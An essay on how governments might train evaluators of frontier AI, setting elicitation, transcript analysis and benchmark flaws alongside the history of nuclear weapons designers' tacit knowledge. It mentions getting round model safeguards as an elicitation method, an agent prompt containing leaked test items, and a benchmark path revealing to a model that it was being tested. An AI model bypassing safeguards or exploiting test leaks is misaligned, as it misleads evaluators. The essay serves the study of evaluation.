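# Tacit knowledge and hands-on model access in training government evaluators of frontier AI

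## What AI evaluators do and what tacit knowledge means

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, together with a judgement about what the result means. A small number of companies make frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, and test their own products. Governments want staff who can evaluate these models independently. Britain has the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which has been building a testing team since November 2023, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

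One argument about how to train AI evaluators draws on studies of nuclear weapons design and laboratory science. Practitioners in those fields have skills that they cannot fully write down, and newcomers learn them over years by doing the work alongside someone who already has them. If evaluating AI requires similar skills, a government has to give its staff real models to practise on long before it needs their verdict, because they cannot learn the skills from manuals alone. Whether evaluating AI requires such skills depends on what evaluators do.

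### One evaluation, from threat to report

A minister might ask whether a new model would help someone break into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* shows roughly what steps evaluators would take to find out, and in what order.

The team starts from the harm and works backwards. It draws up a risk model, which is a chain of steps from something the AI model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, to a harm in the world, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The team uses this chain to decide which capabilities to test and what sort of user to imitate. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should look like an inexperienced person's, and the institute suggests taking them from recordings of such people. There is already little written guidance at this stage. The institute has only a heuristic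 for choosing among threats, which is to favour those with the greatest potential harm and those in areas where government knows things that others don't. Some steps in the chain are too dangerous to test directly, so the team tests a harmless stand-in, and somebody who knows the field has to decide whether it is close enough.

Then the team builds or picks tasks. A common format for cyber skills is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and the model has to find it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of both the British and the American institutes, describe one such test in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They ran Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions, ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. The model worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives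 a model tools and lets it act repeatedly. It could run commands and Python code in an isolated Linux environment and use up to 2.5 million tokens (roughly, fragments of words) per attempt. All of this is explicit knowledge, and anyone with the files can rerun the test. But the files do not show how much 40 competition puzzles reveal about a real attack. The institute lists it as an open question whether to build narrow tasks at all, or larger and more realistic ones.

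A raw score means little without a baseline, so the team also needs results from people, or from other models, on the same tasks. The team must decide how skilled those people should be, whether they may use the internet, how much time they get and whether to reward them for trying hard.

The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute names five methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature (which governs how varied the outputs are), training the model further on the subject, getting round its safeguards, and improving the scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the team obtained and the best the model could have given, which nobody can observe. Evaluators have a standard rule against overestimating performance, which is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another,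 but they have no comparable rule for when to stop trying. The institute drafts its methods, elicitation protocols and the general form of its conclusions before it receives a model, but its staff work out the final prompts, settings and set-up only once they have the model. This is probably the clearest case in the procedure of judgement taking over from written rules.

The test produces transcripts, or logs, which record what the model wrote, the commands it ran and what came back. *Log analysis* here means the systematic study of these records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Dubois et al., 2026) sorts their contents by whether they come from the benchmark (the tasks and their solutions), the scaffold or the model. A run can go on for thousands of steps, so nobody can read everything. The paper recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start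 and end of others. It also recommends looking at near misses, tasks where repeated attempts came out very differently, suspiciously quick successes, and cases where the model solved a hard task but failed an easy one.

In the evaluators' own Cybench run, the model scored lower than they had expected. When they read low-scoring transcripts, they found the model declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They wrote a small program to search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways that change between generations. A newcomer could have followed each of these steps, but the evaluators started investigating because they expected a higher score, and people mostly get such expectations from having seen a lot of scores.

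A low score can also mean that the test is broken. Codification, the turning of know-how into manuals and software, has gone quite far in detecting such flaws. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) contains a rubric explicit enough for a language model to apply. It runs from 0, where every required tool worked throughout, to 3, where a required tool was unavailable so often that the agent failed. A single timeout is enough for a 2. But a 2 is for failures that "plausibly" affect the validity of the result, and a 1 is for "minor or ambiguous" evidence, so a person or a model still has to judge what is plausible.

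Flaws in a test can also make a model look better than it is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent, distributed with the public benchmark TAU-bench, whose prompt included actual test items among its worked examples. The evaluators noticed only after they had finished testing the agent, and they dropped it from their analysis. In another benchmark, AgentHarm, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Evaluators can add both faults to a checklist now, but only because someone first found them by chance.

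The evaluator's last task is to report the results. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing as its ideal. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, manual testing follows for another week or two, and experts may then probe the model for several more weeks. The institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and considers the science too young to certify a model as safe. It would like to fix in advance which results count as crossing a danger threshold, but calls this a longer-term ambition. In the meantime, evaluators have to tell ministers how far to trust a result. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) separate the technical side of such a decision (what is true) from the political side (what to do about it). They argue that politicians may disregard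 expert advice but may not misrepresent how strong the experts' consensus is. To represent it correctly, politicians need evaluators to have conveyed its strength accurately.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea that skilled people know things they cannot say goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes his best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, Polanyi also had a political motive, because he feared state planning of science and tacit knowledge was too personal for a state to possess. The argument about government evaluators, by contrast, is about how a state can acquire some of this knowledge.

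Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to explain how and may even have a wrong theory of it. When we attend to a whole (riding down the road), we rely on many particulars (small muscle movements) without attending to them. Polanyi calls our awareness of the whole focal and our awareness of the particulars subsidiary, and holds that nobody can be aware of the same particular in both ways at once. A rider who concentrated entirely on the separate movements would fall off. Studies of motion can identify some of these movements, and he grants that this may help in training, but the learner still has to discover the knack of putting them together.

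He then extends the idea from bodily skills to recognition, which is much closer to an evaluator's job. He says textbook lists of symptoms are useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. A taxonomist learns to classify new insects only after many years of practice. Reading a transcript and sensing that an apparent failure is not a real one seems to be a similar skill.

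Later writers use the term more loosely. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, *or have not put*, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. This looser definition is more useful for policy, though it covers kinds of knowledge that need quite different training.

### Three kinds, and what each implies for training

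Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, later sorted tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, in a book of 2010.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, either because somebody is keeping it secret or because of what Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls "mismatched saliences", where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. A grandmother's recipe may fail in another kitchen because she never thought to mention that her oven runs hot. Someone could learn this by asking her, or by watching her bake once, and then write it down. This is the hopeful case for training, since good notes and short visits can shorten it a great deal. A fair amount of the knowledge used in elicitation may be of this kind. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, who already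 know which techniques work on their model.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can explain such abilities in principle, but a learner still has to practise, because reading about the mechanics is not enough to stay upright. Evaluators' work involves little physical skill, but Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, count the fluency of a good chess player, or of a physicist at the blackboard, as an intellectual version of the same thing. They see no reason in principle why a person could not develop it alone, given enough exposure. If reading transcripts is a skill of this kind, trainees need many cases with known answers. Old transcripts might be suitable, and a well-run course could cover many more of them in a month than ordinary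 work does.

The third kind belongs to a community. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) treats riding a bicycle in traffic as a separate skill from balancing on one, because it depends on how people in that place behave towards one another on the road. He thinks this collective knowledge is the only kind that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. An evaluator makes the same kind of judgement when asking whether the team has tried hard enough to elicit a capability. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte hold that people can learn collective knowledge only through immersion in the group. If they are right, manuals and simulators do not help much, and the way to save time is to place trainees among working evaluators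 early.

Turner (2013) disputes the third category, arguing in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that the evidence for collective facts is really evidence of social interaction between individuals. Trainees would need contact with skilled people either way, but if Turner is right, a few good teachers might be enough, and a government would not have to reproduce a whole community.

Collins adds that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. This is a problem for the argument about evaluators, because a trainee who cannot get a model to perform does not know whether he needs a memo, six months of practice or a secondment. A tacit skill also does not necessarily take years to learn, since one person can pass relational knowledge to another in an afternoon.

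Researchers can at least estimate how much of a judgement people can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one model to predict human verdicts from the texts themselves, and another to predict them using only written criteria and checkable programs. They then subtract the second model's accuracy from the first's. They call the difference a "gap" and do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. They studied verdicts on stories, jokes, academic papers, software and other material, but researchers could try the same method on evaluators' verdicts about transcripts.

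### Doing the work and talking about it

Not everyone in a government needs the same skill. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialism's work competently, while interactional expertise is mastery of its language without the ability to do the work. Collins coined the term "interactional expertise" after years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. He could argue with them about noise in the instruments, though he was not a physicist.

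Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that conversation cannot teach a practice but can teach an understanding of it, and that this understanding can be as good as the practitioners' own for making technical judgements. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that, in principle, no purely verbal test could distinguish practitioners from experts who learned through conversation alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that it is hard to test.

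If Collins and Evans are right, an official who reviews a company's safety report or decides which tests to commission may never need to run a model. Fewer people would then need years of practice. Some still would, because Collins and Evans also suggest that talk cut off from practice decays or becomes distorted, so reviewers need working evaluators to talk to. The line between reviewing and doing is also unclear. Collins and colleagues concede that they still cannot classify peer reviewers, who mostly talk but plainly contribute.

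Reading alone does not produce either kind of expertise. The standard example is Martin Weinel's study of Thabo Mbeki, summarised on Cardiff University's *Publications* page. As president of South Africa, Mbeki read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. The papers were real, but he lacked the specialists' sense that the scientists who rejected the drug were mavericks and that the field had good reason to discount them. An official who reads AI companies' test reports without knowing any testers is in a similar position.

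### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the case for early hands-on training runs as follows.

1. Skills comparable to AI evaluation, such as weapons design and delicate laboratory measurement, are largely tacit. The evidence is testimony from practitioners, and the record of attempts to copy weapons and experiments from documents. The copying record is the better of the two, since experts have an interest in describing their skill as rare.

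2. Evaluating frontier models resembles those skills. Experiments on elicitation bear on this most directly: if competent people with the same instructions get very different performance out of the same model, something is missing from the instructions. This is the premise most open to doubt. Much of an evaluation is software, which one team can hand to another whole, and that is not true of a plutonium workshop.

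3. Evaluators therefore need practice on real models. This does not quite follow from the first two premises, because some of what is tacit may be merely relational, and better documents would deal with it. What settles it is evidence about which parts of the work people can learn with which kind of access, and whether open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) serve as well for practice as the unreleased models that a government would have to judge.

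4. That practice takes years. Dennis gives roughly ten for an American weapons designer, but a figure from another field is only an analogy. Training times for inspectors and examiners supply more such figures. The record of the government institutes, which had to start testing soon after they opened, is closer to the point, and experiments on faster training show whether the time is fixed at all.

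5. A government that starts after an emergency will be late. This depends on the number of years in the fourth premise and on how much warning the government gets. It also depends on what it can borrow in the meantime, from companies or from allies. "Late" is the right word for what the analogy supports. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a weapons programme, but makes it slower and more expensive, with more failures early on.

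## What nuclear weapons designers say about learning their work

Most of what weapons designers have said publicly about learning their trade comes from one set of interviews. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh wanted to know whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons if states stopped designing them for a couple of generations. Between 1989 and 1991 they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

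The interviewers, who had no security clearance, asked how designers design weapons in general and not about any particular weapon. Their evidence is therefore what designers say about their own skill. Nobody watched the designers work or measured how good their decisions were.

### What the designers meant by judgment

By the late 1980s a designer's main tool was a code, the laboratories' term for a program that simulates how a weapon explodes. A typical code had between 100,000 and a million lines. Most of the physics behind it was well established, but designers did not think the codes were complete. One said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations. Another estimated that the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

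The hardest part to simulate was the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb's second, fusion stage. Modern primaries use "boosting", in which fusion gases inside the primary react and release neutrons that make the fission much more intense. The gases react only once the fission explosion is under way, so boosting is hard to study in a laboratory. If the boost falls short, the second stage may not ignite, and the explosion is then many times weaker than intended.

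Designers therefore adjusted their codes to match real explosions. They used a code to predict a device's yield (the energy it would release), detonated the device under the Nevada desert, and measured the yield. Then they changed the values that theory could not supply until the code's result matched the measurement. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce earlier tests. Even so, predictions were almost never exactly right, and designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it.

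A good match between predicted and measured yield didn't prove that the code was right. The yield is the sum of everything that happened in a tiny fraction of a second, and several different models could produce the same sum. A model that fitted one test might be badly wrong about the next. Sometimes a code gave the correct yield and nobody knew why. Designers could not put instruments where they most wanted them, because instruments there would have stopped the device from working. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were experiments to understand the physics rather than direct tests of a weapon design.

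Designers used judgment for questions that the codes and tests couldn't settle. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe it as a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much a weapon's age, its temperature or a quirk of production will matter. Some of these judgments were mundane. Parts arrived from the factory with nicks and scratches, and it would have cost too much to throw away or fully test every one. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore ruled on 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but found that he couldn't because it was "too dynamic."

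This is fairly close to what AI evaluators do when they decide whether to believe a benchmark score. But the designers eventually got a measured yield to compare with their prediction. Evaluators have no such measurement of the elicitation gap, and they learn that they underestimated a model only if someone later gets better performance from it.

Evaluators get far more attempts than weapons designers did. McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, an anthropologist's account of Los Alamos, reports that a nuclear test took up to several years to prepare and that a complicated one cost tens of millions of dollars. An evaluation team can run a model on the same task hundreds of times. Evaluators should learn a good deal faster than designers did if designers spent most of their training waiting for tests, but they may learn no faster if designers spent it learning to interpret ambiguous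 results. The interviews do not distinguish the time spent on each.

### Five to ten years, then and now

Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer, even one who already knew the relevant physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. A government planning a team should distinguish between these two standards. A person who can test a model without close supervision is probably somewhere between them.

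The designers also said that there were very few good designers. One estimate for the United States in the late 1980s was about fifty, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another interviewee counted about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. The second estimate is 40 percent higher than the first, and there was no qualification that would have settled how many people could do the job. The training times are also experienced people's impressions, and nobody derived them from records of when recruits first did good work.

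New designers learned by working with senior ones, who checked their simulations and their reading of test results. Colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production. Competition to have a design tested was fierce. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received. Senior colleagues therefore rejected most of a young designer's ideas before they could be tested.

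A good part of the weapons designers' training was criticism from people who knew more. AI evaluators can get that kind of training from old transcripts and a demanding supervisor, without access to an unreleased model, though a new government institute may find such a supervisor harder to get than the model.

Los Alamos still gives nearly the same figure. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026), an article in the laboratory's magazine, quotes the physicist Leslie Sherrill as saying that people in weapons design physics take 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. But the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Designers who join now are apparently expected to become competent in about the same time as their predecessors, without ever seeing one of their designs explode.

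People have given the figure of five to ten years both when designers could test weapons and when they could not. Perhaps testing never took up most of the time, and recruits spent most of those years on the physics, the codes and the history of earlier weapons. Perhaps the job has changed, so that a "productive" designer today is someone who can look after old warheads, which requires different skills but happens to take as long to learn. Or "five to ten years" may just be something people at the laboratories say. Gibson's article has no data that would decide between these explanations. The second seems the most likely, given what McNamara saw at Los Alamos, but under any of them the figure is weak evidence about access.

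Secrecy also accounts for some of the time it takes to learn weapons design. Gibson explains that no university teaches the subject, and recruits can't see much of what they need until they have a security clearance. Much of this knowledge is already written down, but the state keeps it secret. Trainee AI evaluators can start on published papers and open-weight models on their first day, so this delay should be shorter for them. Some delay would remain because companies also keep secrets about their models.

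### Who certifies the experts

The laboratories must still certify every year that the American warheads would work. McNamara came to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997, five years after the last test, and spent six years there as an observer and researcher. A senior designer of primaries, whom she calls Robert, told her that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had never had an equivalent because everyone understood that the tests served that purpose. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements.

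Nuclear tests checked the designers as well as the devices. Tests were too expensive to repeat often enough for proper statistics, so the military could not rely on a failure rate. According to McNamara, it trusted the laboratories because their experts had a long record of designing devices that went off as planned.

A new team of AI evaluators has no such record, but it could build one more easily than a weapons laboratory could. Before each test, evaluators could write down the score they expect, or how much they think a better scaffold would raise it, and then compare their prediction with the result. After a year, a minister would have some evidence of whose judgment was good. The exercise only works on real models, and this is a better reason to ask for access than a general appeal to experience, because the government could check whether the predictions improved.

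In response, a group of mid-career and senior designers at Los Alamos set up the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS, in the late 1990s. When McNamara described it, it was a two-year classified programme for people who already had doctorates. Students wrote a thesis and defended it orally before senior designers, who had themselves been certified through nuclear tests and would now certify their successors.

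That arrangement cannot last, because eventually the examiners will not have seen a test either. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a review of the US National Nuclear Security Administration's laboratories, predicted that the share of scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of designing or testing nuclear weapons would reach zero "in the next decade or so", which means about now.

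TITANS has since grown. Gibson describes a three-year course with 10 to 15 students from the divisions for theoretical design and computational physics, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. The laboratory has begun to move parts of the course online. Three years at that pace is at most a year and a half of full-time study, so most of the five to ten years is still ordinary work.

McNamara watched some TITANS classes in 1999. The lecturers, some of whom had been designing weapons since the 1960s, filled their technical lessons with stories about embarrassing failures, lucky discoveries and colleagues who had made an unpromising idea work. She thinks the stories were part of the training because they gave newcomers cases to draw on and a sense of belonging. One student, a physicist who designed secondaries and worked closely with two respected senior designers, told her, "There's a lore to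 doing things." AI evaluators already have similar lore, such as the story of the benchmark agent whose prompt turned out to contain some of the test items. They could teach a lot of it in a few weeks, but someone who knows the stories may still miss a new case.

The laboratories also tried to store what their older staff knew by scanning documents and filming interviews. McNamara doubts that this preserves much, because people write documents for purposes that their colleagues understand, and later readers lack that context. She watched one retiree add notes to data from a 1980s test because someone who had never worked on a test would not know what might have distorted the measurements. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, told Gibson that in his day knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". Los Alamos has continued, making more than 100 recordings in the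 past eight years, but Gibson's article gives no measure of whether people who watch them make better decisions.

### What happened the first time testing stopped

The best evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews concerns an earlier pause, the three-year voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States began in 1958. Older interviewees remembered that people at the laboratories came to rely on their codes more and to trust them more, especially after some of the senior staff had left.

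When testing resumed, the laboratories checked how ageing affected tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosting. Although the designers had become more confident during the moratorium, an underground test showed that they had severely underestimated the effect, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

This episode is more persuasive than a designer saying that his skill is hard to acquire, because a measurement exposed a particular mistake. But it is only one case, and opponents of a new test ban had a reason to bring it up. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that designers now believe they understand the effects that caused the trouble, but that the weapons of that period were less sensitive to errors than modern ones.

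In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future, and they worried about the same thing. One said the scary part was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, particularly if they had designed the weapons themselves or wanted to please somebody in Washington. AI evaluators who stopped testing models themselves and only read companies' reports could also get worse at their work. They might not notice, and ministers would have no easy way to tell.

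### How far to trust the testimony

The designers had something to gain from this testimony, because their jobs and standing depended on testing. If their skill was tacit and needed tests to maintain it, a test ban would destroy it, and this belief suited opponents of a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, and write that perhaps the testimony needs "a pinch of salt".

They offer two replies. The minority of laboratory staff who supported a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The interviewers also spoke to computer specialists, who might have been expected to say that the codes were good enough, since that would have made their own work more important. None did, and some gave good reasons for thinking the opposite. Both replies help only partly, because someone can support a test ban and still enjoy belonging to a small group with a rare skill, and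 the article does not give the number of people in either group.

McNamara notes that many of those who campaigned to preserve old knowledge had worked most closely with the Nevada test site and lost the most when testing stopped. The physicists who built instruments for the tests had been among the most powerful groups at Los Alamos. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. McNamara reads their campaign partly as an attempt to show that they still mattered. They admitted that much of the technology they wanted to document was becoming obsolete.

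A National Academies committee that reviewed the laboratories offers a partly independent check, since it had less at stake. It was most concerned that nobody was practising the whole job of designing a new weapon, from first concept to working prototype, and it thought the experience would be hard to rebuild once lost. But the committee relied partly on the same people. Senior staff from both design laboratories told it that studies on paper were not enough to maintain designers' skills.

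Twenty-three years after the last test, the committee also looked for cases in which the laboratories' internal reviews had missed a problem, but found no clear example. This could mean that the designers' judgment had held up well, or that without tests nobody could find the mistakes. The committee did warn that reviewers who all come from inside a programme may be too close to it to notice subtle weaknesses.

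Like the weapons designers, evaluators who say they need more access to AI models would benefit from getting it, because it would bring them more computing power, staff and influence. The companies have an interest in saying that evaluators don't need more access, because access takes up their engineers' time and exposes things they would like to keep private. A government could use MacKenzie and Spinardi's method and ask people whose interests point the other way. If a company's own testers say that outsiders who can only send queries will miss things, that should count for more than the same statement from a government institute. An institute can strengthen its own case by naming an error it made and showing that access would have prevented it, just as the test of ageing tritium strengthened the weapons designers' case.

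### A skill that many people share and that changes

Another objection is that the interviews make the knowledge seem too concentrated in fifty gifted people, and too easy to lose. McNamara is confident that no single person ever understood everything about a nuclear test. A complicated test involved hundreds of people, including drillers, machinists, radiochemists, crane operators and electricians, and each of them knew their own part and who to ask about the rest. MacKenzie and Spinardi would probably accept much of this, since they call judgment communal and describe how much a weapon's quality depended on its machinists.

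McNamara also argues that the laboratories adapted better than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected. Los Alamos lost staff at first, hiring about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996 while more than 400 left. Then the government put several billion dollars a year into computing and experiments that could stand in for tests, and recruits came. From around 2000 the laboratories worked on formal ways of stating a weapon's margin against failure and their uncertainty about it. Statisticians became more influential, and one of the TITANS students spent a sabbatical with them. By 2006, nearly fifteen years after the last test, nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal, although many of the most experienced people had gone.

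But this is evidence that the laboratories kept their staff, money and reputation, not that their judgments were still correct. The designers were also confident after 1958, and they discovered their mistake only because they started testing again.

If the knowledge belongs to a team, evaluators should not all ask for the same access. Someone who builds scaffolds has to run the latest models nearly every day. A biologist who decides whether a model's answer would help an attacker may need only the transcripts and a colleague who can explain how the team produced them. A government could hire some trained specialists, as the weapons laboratories did with their machinists and electricians. It would then need long training only for the few people whose work is done nowhere else. The time it takes to train one person from scratch is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to form a team.

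A steady supply of work on real weapons kept the laboratories going, even though the work itself changed. AI models change much faster than warheads do, and a technique for getting the most out of one model may be useless on the next. Evaluators would then need regular access for as long as they do the job, not just for a few intensive months at the start. But rapid change also weakens the case for a ten-year apprenticeship. If skills go out of date that quickly, a veteran's oldest experience is not worth much, and a good newcomer has less to catch up on.

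Designers also need more judgment for some weapons than for others. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that all but their oldest interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, which the laboratories had made as small and light as possible. Some designers called this working "near the cliff", because a slight change in conditions could make the weapon fail. Everyone agreed that experience mattered for these weapons. For larger and simpler weapons, one source said, much of the physics is "quite forgiving", and the need for judgment is more open to dispute.

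AI evaluations probably include both kinds. If a model repeatedly completes a dangerous task under sound conditions, a fairly inexperienced team can report that. Experience matters more when a model fails narrowly and someone has to decide whether it would have succeeded with a better scaffold. A team with poor elicitation may not recognise a close case, because the model will seem to be failing by a wide margin. A new institute could reasonably start by reporting clear successes, and treat its reports of failure with more caution until its staff have a track record.

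Practice can also cause political trouble. In 1998 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system. Managers said the test was meant to keep the engineers' skills sharp. Critics accused the laboratory of evading the limits Congress had put on weapons design, and Sandia cancelled the project. AI evaluators who practise getting dangerous capabilities out of a model could face a similar accusation, because the exercise can look to outsiders much like what they are guarding against.

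## Whether weapons and experiments could be copied from documents

Weapons designers had reasons to describe their skill as rare, so it helps to look at people who tried to repeat their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi test two predictions against the history of nuclear weapons programmes. If the documents contained everything that mattered, a capable team should have succeeded quickly with them alone. If some of the knowledge was tacit, a team without experienced people should have struggled even with complete files, and its product should have differed from the original.

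These cases are natural experiments, in which the amount of contact with experienced people varied without anyone arranging it. Money, urgency and industrial capacity varied too, so a country that took five years to build a bomb may have spent that time learning the necessary skills or building reactors.

### Livermore had the files

The United States opened its second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in September 1952. Staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, including its diagrams and data, but they lacked experience. The founder, Edward Teller, had spent the war at Los Alamos mostly on early research towards a hydrogen bomb, and had done little practical design of fission bombs. Most of the other early staff came from a group of about forty people at Berkeley, around half of them postdoctoral physicists. The two laboratories also got on badly, as Los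 Alamos staff resented Teller's criticism of them, so the newcomers could not easily consult the people who knew the answers.

Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened, and others did not begin to trust it as a design organisation until 1956.

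Dennis takes this as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without tacit knowledge. It is better evidence than most, because Livermore could draw on the national stock of nuclear material and did not have to build an industry first. But, as Dennis acknowledges, Livermore had decided to do things differently from Los Alamos rather than copy it, and its first two devices used a material that its designers hoped would make bombs smaller.

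Inexperience and ambitious design could each explain Livermore's failures, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. An untried design can fail even when experienced people build it, and several foreign programmes had failed tests after their first successes. Livermore could have separated the two causes by building a standard Los Alamos bomb from the files. Inexperience may also have contributed to the ambition, since people who had seen more devices fail might have started with a safer design.

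A new government institute that starts by inventing its own AI evaluations would have the same difficulty telling whether odd results came from the tests or the staff. It would learn more about its staff by first repeating an evaluation whose result it already knows.

### Two attempts at the same bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki.

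The Soviet team worked from a fairly detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had given to Soviet intelligence. No one on the team had worked on the American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet work on the bomb, received the papers in the second half of 1945. His team had already begun its own design but thought a copy would be safer. It exploded the copy in 1949, after four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original.

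Khariton said later that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. As the leader of a national project, he had a motive to play down a spy's contribution, but other details support him. The engineering gave his scientists more trouble than the physics, and in 1948 the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy. The documents did save the team from dead ends. The Americans had pursued several routes at once because they did not know which would work, while the Soviet team could concentrate on one.

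Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, in many different divisions. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had left their written records behind, so they wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs's memory was outstanding because he had been collecting the same information for the Soviet Union. The group could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but they knew much less about how to make the components, because none of them had taken part in every stage. Britain began its project in 1947 and tested its first bomb in 1952.

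The British did not end up with a copy either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight. This requirement led them to change the central part of the design in 1950, and they changed it again in 1951. AI evaluators can expect smaller versions of this problem. A scaffold that runs well on a company's systems may need rebuilding for a government network with stricter security rules, after which the test is no longer quite the same.

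All three countries badly underestimated how many people they would need. The first plan for Los Alamos allowed for just over forty people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium. When Khariton asked for 70 people for his weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times more. In 1944 the British planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people outside the industrial grades, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

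Some of these planners were among the best physicists in the world. They knew the part of the job that physicists write down and assumed it was most of the job. Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI evaluation, where the published part (the benchmark, the scaffold, the score) looks nearly complete.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for each programme, so readers can check whether having experienced people or a design to copy made a country faster.

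| Programme | Had people from an earlier design team | Tried to copy a design | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | No | Yes | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No | No | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | No | No | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

Britain had experienced people, but its programme took a year longer than the Soviet Union's, which had only papers. It took as long as France's, which apparently had no design to copy and nobody who had designed a bomb before. The comparison does not support the idea that contact with experienced people shortens a programme, but five countries are too few to rule it out, and the dates mostly reflect factors other than experience.

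### Missing skill and missing industry

Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and this usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American reactors at Hanford. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium. Britain had less to spend on nuclear material than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nobody can tell from these dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

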